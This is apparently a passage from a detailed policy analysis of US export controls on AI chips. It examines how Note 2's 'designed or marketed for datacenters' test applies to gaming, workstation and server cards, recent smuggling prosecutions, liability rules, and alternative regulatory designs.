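The fifth row matters most because it covers the workstation and gaming cards that Note 2 can exclude, and its cases are the hardest to notice. Such a card needs no ".z" in its description, and the papers need not state its TPP. The officer would have to look up the part number, calculate the figures and realize that the exporter was relying on Note 2. The last row is much easier to enforce, because an officer who finds an RTX 5090 without a 3A090-related entry can identify the mistake without deciding what the card is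 for.

Tariff codes are almost no help in verifying a classification. They group goods by their physical characteristics, so two editions of one card normally have the same code. For example, subheading 8473.30 of the international tariff system covers parts and accessories for computers, which can include both gaming cards and server cards.

The part number on a card is the most useful marking because it identifies the edition, but labels help only if they are accurate. In one case that prosecutors announced in 2025, workers at US warehouses allegedly put a fictitious brand on Nvidia chips and described them as generic parts (Newsio, 2025). An officer who suspects false labeling has to open the box and perhaps run the card.

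Goods exported correctly can also be diverted later. A reexport from Malaysia to China involves no US export filing, so US officials depend on foreign customs records, the seller's files and visits to the declared site.

### When a buyer moves the card into a server

Note 2 concerns how companies designed and marketed a card, so the card's classification does not change merely because the buyer installs it in a rack. Suppose a Shanghai design studio buys 50 cards with a TPP of 3,000, uses them for animation and later moves them to a server room to train an AI model. If Note 2 excluded the cards' chips when the exporter shipped them, 3A090 does not require a license for the move.

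The rules are less clear for a card that falls under 3A090, such as an RTX 5090 that entered China under NAC. The EAR also regulate transfers within a country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user, so switching a card from games to AI training could be a transfer even if the owner keeps it.

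License exception ACA covers transfers within China of 3A090.a items that are not designed or marketed for data centers, and an owner's decision to change how a card is used does not alter its design or marketing. But ACA requires a written purchase order, and an owner who moves its own cards is not buying them from anyone. The drafters seem to have had resales in mind. A cautious owner would ask BIS before changing the use. If a buyer rebuilds the cards and advertises them for servers, the buyer is marketing them for data centers, and ACA no longer covers them.

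Other rules apply to the studio's cards even if Note 2 excluded them. They all depend on who receives an item or what the recipient will do with it:

- **Weapons and military intelligence.** A license may be necessary if a party knows that the items will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. According to the 2025 guidance, this can include training an AI model for a company with headquarters in China, if the party knows that the model will serve such a purpose. Commercial training alone does not meet that condition.
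- **Supercomputers.** Section 744.23 covers many chips and computers outside 3A090 if the exporter knows that they will go into a supercomputer in China. The studio's 50 cards would fall far short of that.
- **Named companies.** BIS's Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that need a license to receive US goods. For most of them, the requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including gaming cards.

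The seller's knowledge matters under these rules. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. In the 2025 guidance, BIS warned exporters not to "self-blind" and listed signs that should prompt questions, including an order that sends more chips to a residential address than one person could use, and a data center whose operator cannot confirm that it has enough power and cooling for the servers. BIS also recommends extra scrutiny of data centers with 10 megawatts or more of power for advanced chips.

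BIS wrote that list for products with 3A090.a chips, so it does not formally cover a card that Note 2 excludes, but an exporter can still learn from it. If a customer with a three-room office orders 2,000 gaming cards, the order does not change how the manufacturer designed or marketed them, but it should prompt questions about whether they are for a supercomputer or a hidden buyer. If the seller responds by recommending a server layout, its emails may also become evidence that it marketed the cards for data centers.

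The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that the license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies still applies to their offices in other countries. Until further notice, the guidance does not require genuine data-center operators who otherwise follow the EAR to stop using equipment they already have.

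### Prosecutions

The best-known US prosecution involving gaming cards began in California in August 2025. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* announced charges against two 28-year-olds under the Export Control Reform Act, the main statute behind the EAR. Prosecutors alleged that the pair knowingly exported AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

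Karen Freifeld reported that the pair's company, ALX Solutions, bought more than 200 of Nvidia's H100 server chips between August 2023 and July 2024 and declared end users in Singapore and Japan. The defendants also allegedly shipped PNY's version of the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card. According to PC Gamer, prosecutors counted at least 20 shipments, including a falsely labeled one in late 2024, and said neither the defendants nor the company had applied for a license. There appears to be no public report of a plea, trial or sentence since then.

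Neither product raises a difficult question about data-center use. The H100 is a server chip with a TPP of about 15,800. The RTX 4090 has a TPP above 4,800, so the data-center test could help the defendants only through License Exception NAC, which would have required them to notify BIS before shipping. A false label would be hard to reconcile with that notice.

The most prominent later cases involve server products. In October 2025, a Texas businessman and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Dallas Express. He faced up to ten years in prison, and the company faced fines of up to twice its gross gain. A year later, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reported an arrest over $300 million of Nvidia AI servers. Prosecutors say the shipments went through Malaysia and Singapore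 with false paperwork. A broker pleaded guilty the same month, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, a December 2026 overview, describes relabeled goods, companies that appeared legitimate, and an inspection involving 2,107 servers. The cases concern where the equipment went and who lied about it. No public case appears to have depended on the meaning of "designed or marketed for use in datacenters."

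Prosecutors have good reasons to avoid the phrase. They don't need to argue about coolers or brochures in a case about H100s, and a false export filing can be a crime in its own right. BIS can also act without interpreting the phrase, by informing a company that a particular product needs a license. In April 2025 it did this with Nvidia's H20, a data-center chip designed to stay below the thresholds. The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence of how many exporters wrongly rely on Note 2. A seller that misclassifies a workstation card may use its real name, an accurate label and the customer's true address, which leaves investigators no obvious lead.

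### Civil and criminal liability

For an ordinary civil violation, BIS does not have to prove that the exporter meant to break the rules. In a comment on the May 2026 guidance, the law firm Hogan Lovells warned that BIS could enforce the license requirement for advanced chips on a "strict liability" basis. BIS would have to show, on the balance of the evidence, that the EAR applied to the item, that the shipment needed a license, and that the exporter sent it without a license or a valid exception.

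If the exporter relied on Note 2, the second point includes the data-center test. BIS would need to prove only design or marketing, and it could use a passive cooler as evidence of design or a rack-server brochure as evidence of marketing. An honest mistake about what "designed or marketed for data centers" means would not be a defense. Some other civil charges, such as selling an item while knowing that a violation has occurred, do require knowledge.

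The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of an inflation-adjusted fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction. Fortune (2026) reported that BIS imposed a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials in February 2026 for shipping $126 million of chip-making equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. The penalty was exactly twice the value of the goods and made up about 60 percent of the nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures that BIS had announced over 12 months for illegal shipments of semiconductor technology to China.

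A criminal conviction under the Export Control Reform Act requires willfulness. Prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant made or took part in the unlawful export and knew the conduct was unlawful. They do not normally have to prove that the defendant knew the item's exact ECCN. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

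The vagueness of the phrase protects a defendant more in a criminal case than in a civil one. Suppose a company ships $2.5 million of workstation cards to China with accurate papers, after writing a memo that explains why Note 2 excludes them. BIS later finds that the company had offered the same cards for rack servers and concludes that they needed a license. The company could owe a civil penalty of up to $5 million, or possibly more if BIS charges multiple violations. A criminal case would be weak, because the memo suggests that the company believed the export was lawful.

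Suppose the company's lawyer had warned that the rack advertisements brought the cards under 3A090, and a manager responded by deleting the advertisements, backdating the memo and telling staff to call the cards "office parts." The legal question would be the same, but prosecutors would have strong evidence of willfulness. If the company instead discovers an honest mistake, it can report the mistake to BIS under § 764.5 of the EAR. BIS treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce a penalty, although the company remains liable for the shipments.

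## Whether the law should use intended use at all

A company can owe millions of dollars over a brochure because Note 2 depends on what a chip is for. BIS could avoid most such disputes by controlling chips only for their measured performance, or by deciding for itself which products are for data centers. The case for keeping intended use in the rule is as follows:

1. Training a large AI system takes many chips that exchange data quickly.
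2. A chip's design and marketing are a good guide to whether buyers will use it that way.
3. A limit based only on performance would control more consumer products with each generation.
4. BIS should therefore use design and marketing to separate chips with similar performance.

### Whether AI training needs many linked chips

Training a large model on gaming cards requires many cards working together. A common training method stores about 16 bytes of data for each parameter (a number that training adjusts), so a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 512 gigabytes. That would fill the memory of 16 RTX 5090 gaming cards, which would have to exchange results at every step.

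Once training is finished, the same model can run on one card, because it takes up only 16 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits per parameter. An operator can serve more users by adding cards that never communicate with each other. Some training work can also be divided this way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, and copies of the model on separate machines can make the attempts.

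The premise therefore supports the phrase only to the extent that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is worried about training, and its stated concern has varied. In January 2025, BIS referred to both "development and deployment" of Chinese AI models (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A year later, it required Chinese buyers of certain server chips to limit their own customers' access for inference as well as training. In its summary of the November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS returns to training and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

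### How well design and marketing predict use

In an ordinary market, a chip's design and marketing predict its use well. A bank that wants a server buys a server card, because it comes with support and fits the rack. Design and marketing predict use less well where export controls have removed server cards from sale. In 2025, Chinese factories were moving RTX 5090 chips into blower cards for AI servers, which only makes sense if buyers there could not easily get the intended product. Reports of this trade show demand, but they don't show how much AI work runs on such cards.

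Workstation cards weaken the premise even without a shortage. Lenovo sells some of them in rack servers as a standard option, so the label "workstation" is a poor predictor of where a given card will be used.

The label can also cover chips that are poorly suited to training large models. Nvidia's L4 is plainly a data-center card, but it has a memory bandwidth of only 300 gigabytes per second and no fast link to other cards. Its design and marketing correctly predict that it will run in a data center, but they don't show that anyone will train a large model on it. BIS is mainly concerned with a chip's use, which the test predicts less well than its location.

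### Whether performance limits would catch more consumer products

Nvidia's gaming cards support this premise. The figures below are calculated from dense performance.

| Generation | Upper-midrange card | TPP | Top card | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | RTX 3070 | 1,300 | RTX 3090 | 2,270 |
| 2022–2023 | RTX 4070 | 1,870 | RTX 4090 | 5,290 |
| 2025 | RTX 5070 | 1,980 | RTX 5090 | 6,700 |

Midrange cards passed 1,600, the lowest total processing performance threshold in 3A090, between 2020 and 2023. The RTX 5070, which launched at $549, has a performance density of about 7.5. Without Note 2, exporters would need a license to send it to China.

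The growth is uneven, though. The midrange card gained more than 40 percent in one generation and only about 6 percent in the next. BIS could also raise a performance limit every year or two, which would keep most consumer cards below it without having to consider their purpose. But this depends on BIS making the updates, and the 3A090 thresholds were the same in August 2026 as in October 2023, although Nvidia had released a new generation of cards in between.

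Note 2 has the same weakness, because its TPP ceiling of 4,800 is also a fixed performance limit. Intended use therefore only postpones the problem of rising consumer performance. Nvidia's top gaming card was already above the ceiling when BIS wrote the note. The RTX 5080 is still below it, with a TPP of about 3,600, but if performance rises 27 percent per generation, as it did for the top card between 2022 and 2025, its second successor will exceed the ceiling.

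### What the 4,800 ceiling limits

Defenders of the phrase can concede that some labels will be wrong but argue that the 4,800 TPP ceiling limits the damage. A chip wrongly excluded from control under Note 2 has less than a third of the TPP of an H100 server chip. For a chip at or above the ceiling, a wrong label can at most make a shipment to China eligible for License Exception NAC, so BIS still receives a notice and can require a license.

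This reply works well for a single chip but less well for a large order. A buyer needs four to five RTX 5080s to match the TPP of an H100, and Note 2 does not limit how many cards a buyer can have. BIS added the density measure because it expected buyers to combine smaller chips. At present, the main obstacle to doing this with gaming cards is that they lack fast links and have less memory. These limits are a substantial obstacle to training but only a slight one to running finished models.

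### Three cards for comparing the alternatives

The alternatives are easier to judge when applied to specific products. The RTX 5080 is a gaming card, the RTX 4500 Ada is a workstation card, and the L4 is a low-power server card.

| | RTX 5080 | RTX 4500 Ada | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 3,600 | 2,540 | 1,940 |
| Performance density | 9.5 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 960 | 432 | 300 |
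| Memory (GB) | 16 | 24 | 24 |
| Fast chip-to-chip link | No | No | No |

The next table shows whether, under each test, an exporter would need a license or an exception to send each card to China. The first two cards are assumed to be designed and marketed only for desktop computers.

| Test | RTX 5080 | RTX 4500 Ada | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | No | No | Yes |
| Present thresholds without Note 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
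| TPP limit of 4,800 alone | No | No | No |
| Memory-bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB per second | No | No | No |
| Mass-market exclusion | No | No | No, if shops stock it |
| Exemption for cluster-blocking hardware | No, if fitted | No, if fitted | No, if fitted |
| Published list of data-center products | No | No | Yes |
| Presumption that the maker must rebut | No, after rebuttal | Probably not, after rebuttal | Yes |

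### Performance limits alone

The simplest change would be to delete Note 2 and keep the TPP and density thresholds. An exporter could then classify any card from its data sheet and die area. But the L4 has the lowest TPP and the lowest density of the three cards, so any minimum limit on either figure, or on both together, that covers the L4 also covers the other two. To control the L4 but not the faster cards, BIS would need a rule that treated higher performance more leniently.

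BIS would therefore have to either control all three cards, which would mean requiring licenses for ordinary gaming cards, or release all three and let low-power server cards go to China freely. A single TPP limit of 4,800 would release all three. It would also reopen a loophole that BIS closed in 2023, since designers could avoid the limit by dividing one large server chip into several smaller ones.

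Makers can avoid a performance limit by slowing a chip down. If the slowdown is permanent, the limit has worked, because the buyer gets a slower chip. But a buyer might be able to undo a slowdown made in firmware (software stored on the card), so BIS would need tests of real products.

### The industry's argument about chips below 4,800

In its January 2024 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association argued for easing the treatment of small data-center chips. Its reasoning was roughly that the government must regard a TPP below 4,800 as less dangerous, because Note 2 leaves chips at that level uncontrolled if they are not for data centers. The association argued that a data-center chip with the same TPP is no more powerful, so there is no national-security reason to deny it License Exception NAC merely because its performance density is 5.92 or more.

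The association objected to density as a bar to NAC, but its proposal would keep the data-center label. Under the proposal, the L4 would need a notification instead of a license, while the RTX 4500 Ada would still need neither. This is a narrower argument than the one people sometimes attribute to the association, that the label has no security purpose below 4,800.

The best argument for the data center label is that TPP per chip is the wrong measure of danger for products that customers install in large numbers. About eight L4s match the TPP of one H100. At 72 watts each, they use about 590 watts in total, compared with up to 700 for the H100. A data center with limited power could get as much theoretical performance from the smaller cards, along with about 195 gigabytes of memory. Chips this efficient usually also have high performance density. Gaming chips can be just as dense, but they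 mostly go to people who buy one at a time, so the label does have a security purpose.

The answer is less convincing for training. An L4 exchanges data with the rest of the computer at up to 64 gigabytes per second, about a fourteenth of the H100's NVLink speed, so eight L4s are a poor substitute for an H100 on a large training run. If BIS cares mainly about training, the association's proposal is reasonable, since BIS would still learn from NAC notifications who was buying the cards and how many. If BIS also wants to slow the deployment of Chinese AI systems, it has a reason to keep the license requirement.

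### Limits on memory bandwidth or links

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read and write its memory, and often determines how fast it can run a large model. The January 2026 review policy for China and Macau combines a bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second with its TPP limit of 21,000. These limits affect only how the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews license applications.

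The policy is still useful as a model because BIS has worked out how to check the numbers. The applicant must explain any change in the specifications since the chip's launch. An independent US laboratory tests the chips and chooses its own sample. According to the rule's summary, the chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. That condition prevents a company from designing a new chip to fit just inside the limits, as Nvidia did with the A800 after BIS limited connection speed in 2022. The condition would be too strict for a permanent rule, since no future product could qualify.

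Replacing the data-center test with a memory-speed limit of 6,500 would release all three cards by a wide margin. A much lower limit would not help either, because the L4 has the slowest memory of the three, so any limit that covered it would also cover the other two. A limit of 250 would cover all three cards, and a limit of 500 would cover only the gaming card.

A limit on chip-to-chip links would also exempt all three, but for a better reason, since none of them has the fast links that large-scale training needs most. The limit would treat the L4 like the desktop cards it resembles rather than like the H100. Makers could avoid it by selling server chips without fast links, and buyers would then have to connect the chips through slower network equipment. The resulting cluster would be worse at training but could still run finished models well. A link limit is therefore a good alternative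 only if BIS is willing to leave chips for inference uncontrolled.

### The mass-market exclusion

The Semiconductor Industry Association also proposed excluding chips that are "not susceptible of effective control because of the way they are sold." It modeled the proposal on the EAR's General Software Note, which exempts certain software that anyone can buy. A chip would qualify if it was sold at retail without restriction and users could install it themselves.

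The reasoning is that a license requirement achieves little if a buyer can walk into a shop in another country and carry the product away. This is more persuasive for software, which people can copy for free, than for graphics cards. A customer who wants 5,000 cards has to find, buy and ship 5,000 physical objects, and officials have a chance to notice at each stage.

The exclusion would clearly remove the RTX 5080 from 3A090 and would normally remove the RTX 4500 Ada. It could also remove the L4, because online shops stock it. The proposed text has no performance ceiling, so it would also remove the RTX 5090 and perhaps the RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards. Those cards now need a license or NAC for China.

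Sellers could easily abuse the exclusion. A company could list a server card in an online shop at full price, keep a few in stock and sell the rest to cloud companies in bulk, without changing the card. BIS could reduce the problem by requiring that most sales be at retail and by keeping the 4,800 ceiling. But it would need sales figures from the maker, which don't exist for a new card. The exclusion is easier to check than "marketed for use in datacenters," but it gives sellers even more control over whether a card is restricted.

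### Hardware that blocks large clusters

In October 2023, BIS invited ideas for technical solutions that would exempt products otherwise covered by 3A090 and 4A090. One approach is to build chips that cannot work together in large numbers. For example, a chip could exchange data at full speed only with a few other chips registered during manufacture, and slow down all other connections. This would not affect a gamer with one card, but an engineer with four linked workstation cards would need the limit to be at least four cards. An L4 with the same restriction could still run small models, so Nvidia could sell it to a Chinese factory for inspecting parts without supplying a training cluster.

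The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed such "on-chip governance." It warned that foreign customers would avoid US chips for fear of surveillance, and doubted that anyone could track more than a trillion semiconductors a year. But only a tiny share of those chips are fast enough to fall under 3A090, and a limit on connections need not report anyone's location. The worry about lost customers is realistic, though. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip.

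The technical problem is more serious. A graphics card without a special link sends its data through the computer's ordinary slot and network. The card can't easily distinguish data for a training run from data for a game or a film, so blocking all such traffic would make it useless. Nvidia tried a similar restriction in 2021, when it sold gaming cards that slowed down if they detected cryptocurrency mining. It then released a test driver that removed the limit from one model, and miners later found ways around it on others. AI training should be harder to detect than mining, which is a simple, repetitive calculation.

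### Controlling the data center

BIS could also base controls on where a chip will run instead of its purpose, as it has done for some transactions since 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that under the new § 744.24, an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau and other D:5 countries. That equals about 760 H100s or 1,800 RTX 5090s.

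The section covers separate sites if they share work through a network, and it also applies if an operator changes the use of its chips after the export. The product's advertising doesn't matter. This test is closer to BIS's concern than a label on a card is, and an operator can at least calculate whether it exceeds the limit. An operator could try to avoid the limit by dividing Chinese customers among unconnected sites, or by accepting a false account of who owns those customers.

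But § 744.24 requires a license only for chips and products that are already on the control list. About 3,400 RTX 5080s would together exceed 12 million TPP, but if Note 2 excludes their chips, § 744.24 does not require a license for them, however many a Chinese customer uses. The L4 is covered because its intended use keeps it in 3A090. For chips below 4,800 TPP, the new control therefore still depends on the old phrase "designed or marketed for data centers". BIS could change that by applying § 744.24 to every chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more, whatever its intended use. Small sales would still not need a license, and exporters would need one only if they knew the chips were for a large site.

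### A published list of products

A list of data-center products would settle most cases immediately. BIS could name the L4 and its part numbers, and an exporter or customs officer could look them up. BIS could leave out the RTX 5080 and the RTX 4500 Ada, even though both are faster than the L4, because a list doesn't have to follow a formula.

BIS would still need a standard for deciding what to include, but it would answer the data-center question once for each product, in public, instead of leaving each exporter to answer it privately. Competitors with similar cards could also see whether BIS treated them alike. In its comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for a comparable register of licenses by product category and key features, since companies now rely on rumors and market research to guess what BIS will approve.

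The burden seems manageable because only a few companies make chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more, and each releases a limited number of cards a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already keeps longer lists for another purpose. In January 2025, it named 33 approved chip designers and 24 approved packaging companies.

A company could avoid a list by changing a product's name or part number. A list also falls behind when a company releases a new card. BIS could fix both problems by setting a default status for any product that meets the thresholds but isn't yet on the list. If the default were "controlled," makers would have a strong reason to apply early. Lists are less useful for rebuilt cards, since a workshop in China won't ask BIS to classify its work.

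### The presumption for chip factories

BIS already uses such a default at the start of the supply chain. Foundries, which make chips that other companies design, may not know what a customer's chip can do. According to the January 2025 foundry rule, customers had reason to understate their chips' performance, and contracts could prevent foundries from examining the design. Even with the design file, a foundry could find it hard to calculate the performance.

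BIS therefore preferred "verifiable technical metrics," and gave process node and transistor count as examples. A foundry immediately knows its own process node, the generation of manufacturing technology it used, and can get the number of transistors from the company that packages the chip.

Under Note 1 to 3A090.a, the Bureau of Industry and Security applies "a presumption that the item is 3A090.a and designed or marketed for datacenters" when a foundry or packaging company exports, reexports or transfers a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometer node or below, or with non-planar transistors. The presumption covers data-center purpose as well as performance, without distinguishing chips designed for data centers from those marketed for them. It applies only to foundries and packaging companies, not to resellers or graphics-card makers.

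Under the 2025 text, a company could overcome the presumption in three ways:

- An approved or authorized chip designer supplies a data sheet or other statement of TPP and performance density that shows the chip is outside 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that it is below the transistor limits.
- An approved packaging company packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

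None of these lets a company prove directly that a chip is not for data centers. This is a problem for a chip like the RTX 5080, whose TPP and density meet the thresholds in 3A090.a. The figures alone can't show that it is outside the paragraph, so Nvidia would have to explain that Note 2 excludes it. A data sheet that describes a gaming product might be enough, but Note 1 mentions only performance figures.

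The note also appears to contain a drafting error. Its last paragraph requires companies to presume that chips below the transistor limits are controlled, although two earlier paragraphs release those chips. The preamble gives the sensible version, in which the presumption remains for chips above the limits. BIS corrected another part of the entry in February 2025 but repeated this wording.

### Problems with the presumption and its present status

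In March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out how many harmless chips a default can cover. It asked BIS to exempt:

- chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for AI training;
- the small batches of prototypes that several customers share on one silicon wafer;
- test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process.

It also found a timing problem. A foundry might need the packaging company's attestation before sending it a chip, but the packaging company could not examine the finished package until the chip had arrived. Factories also add "dummy" transistors, which do no calculations but make production more even, and the association wanted BIS to exclude them from the count. These details suggest that even a measurable test needs careful definitions.

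The November 2026 rule left the presumption in force but gave some designers fewer ways to overcome it. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and the result depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Comments on the rule are due by 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) had earlier moved the deadline for designers to apply for approved status from 13 April to 31 December 2026.

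### A presumption for graphics cards

BIS could adapt this method to Note 2. It could presume that every chip that meets a density threshold and has a TPP from 1,600 to below 4,800 is for data centers, and let the maker rebut the presumption once for each part number by submitting the card's data sheet, sales plans and a description of its physical features. Nvidia could easily rebut the presumption for the RTX 5080. It could probably do so for the RTX 4500 Ada too, although it would have to explain why Lenovo sells the card in rack servers, but it would have no plausible case for the L4.

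A maker might submit only the evidence that helped it, as it can now when it classifies its own products. But the filing would be a formal statement to BIS, and a false one could bring penalties. BIS would also see the evidence before export. It could require the maker to report new server partnerships, and could withdraw the exclusion for later shipments if sales no longer matched the filing. A reseller could rely on the result unless its own marketing differed, so it would not have to guess at the designer's plans.

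The strongest version would combine this presumption with a published list of the results. It would keep the one real advantage of intended use, the ability to treat a slow server card more strictly than a fast gaming card. No threshold for performance or memory speed can do that for these three products. It would also move the hard decisions from thousands of exporters to BIS and a few chip makers. It would delay new consumer cards, so BIS would need a short deadline, and perhaps approval should be automatic if BIS missed it.

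If BIS decides that low-power server cards don't need a license, it doesn't need all of this system. It could drop the phrase for chips below 4,800 and rely on the November 2026 control for large sites, as long as it extended that control to the chips it released from the license requirement.

### Bills in Congress and other countries' rules

A bill can keep the data-center test without mentioning it by defining the products it covers by their ECCNs. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, did this with ECCNs including 3A090 and 4A090. The bill would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. A card that Note 2 excludes would therefore also have escaped the location requirement, and a mistake about the card's purpose would have affected how both the export controls and the Act applied to it.

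In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began to require permits for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. The announcement did not include a data-center test. Its broad description leaves officials free to decide what counts. That may suit a country that mainly wants to stop smuggling through its ports, but it gives a company with a fast workstation card less guidance than Note 2 does.

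Differences between countries' rules matter less than they would for most products, because the US rules apply to many foreign-made chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of the provision covering advanced chips made abroad with US technology. A company in Taiwan or Germany may therefore have to decide whether its chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" even if its own government has never used the phrase. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained in 2024 that governments with similar product lists had not adopted similar controls on end uses and end users. If that is still true and the US replaced Note 2 with a control on large data centers, allies would find that control harder to copy than a list of products.
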